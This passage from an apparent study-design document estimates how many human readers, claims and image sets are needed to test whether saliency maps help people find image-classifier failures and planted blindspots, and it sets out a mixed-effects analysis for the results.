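Claims by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, because one person may be observant while another may write "the object is too small" for almost every set. Claims about the same set of images are also correlated, because the same images can mislead everyone who sees them.

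If two readers write "broccoli on pizza", the same new images test both claims, so the verdicts should be identical and the two claims are effectively one observation. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the 120 claims about groups from Domino and PlaneSpot contained only 82 distinct claims, counting repeats within each group once.

A rough correction multiplies the required number of claims by

$$1 + (a - 1)\,\rho_{\text{reader}} + (b - 1)\,\rho_{\text{set}},$$

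where $a$ is the number of claims each reader writes in a condition and $b$ is the number of readers per set. The two correlations $\rho$ measure how strongly the verdicts on two claims go together if the claims share a reader or a set. Suppose $a = 4$, $b = 3$, $\rho_{\text{reader}} = 0.1$ and $\rho_{\text{set}} = 0.3$. The factor is $1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.9$, so 190 independent claims become about 360. The correlations are guesses, and a pilot should estimate them.

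Some claims will also be impossible to test. Johnson and colleagues found enough matching images for only 76% of theirs. At that rate, the full comparison needs about 475 claims per condition on natural failures. Each reader writes four claims in each of three conditions, so this takes about 119 readers with maps and 119 without. Each of the three ways of choosing images must supply about 160 sets. At four sets per class, that requires about 40 combinations of model and class, whereas the published study used one model and five classes.

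Adding sets is better than adding readers per set. If only one person read each set, the factor would fall to 1.3, and matching 190 independent claims would take about 250 claims instead of 360. But then nobody could measure agreement between readers. A sensible compromise is to give most sets to one reader each and a random sample to three.

For planted blindspots, each reader's result on a model counts as one observation. The standard errors that Plumb and colleagues report for discovery rates across 100 models, 0.03 to 0.04, imply a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Using the larger value, a difference of 0.15 in discovery rate requires

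$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.4^2}{0.15^2} \approx 112$$

readers per condition, each with a different model. That means another 224 people, because each reader again takes part in three conditions. People may vary more than algorithms do, so this number also needs a pilot.

The whole study would therefore involve about 460 readers, fewer than half as many as Colin and colleagues tested. Paying them \$20 each would cost about \$9,200. Checking the claims would take more organisation. The natural failures alone would produce 2,850 claims, and looking through 80 candidate images for each would mean viewing up to 228,000 images. At two seconds per image, this would take about 127 hours, though duplicate claims would reduce the total.

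The analysis can account for these dependencies with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much results vary between readers and between sets:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \mu + \alpha_{\text{images}} + \beta_{\text{maps}} + \gamma_{\text{images, maps}} + u_{\text{reader}} + v_{\text{set}} + w_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of how the study chose the images, $\beta$ is the effect of the maps, and $\gamma$ lets the effect of the maps vary with how the study chose the images. The last three terms account for differences between readers, sets and classes (with a separate term for each class of each model).

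The design also removes some of this variation. The same sets appear with and without maps, so differences in their difficulty largely cancel when the team estimates the effect of the maps. Every reader sees images chosen in all three ways, so differences in readers' skill largely cancel when the team compares those ways. The estimate of 475 claims was calculated without either benefit, so it is probably somewhat too high if the guessed correlations are about right.
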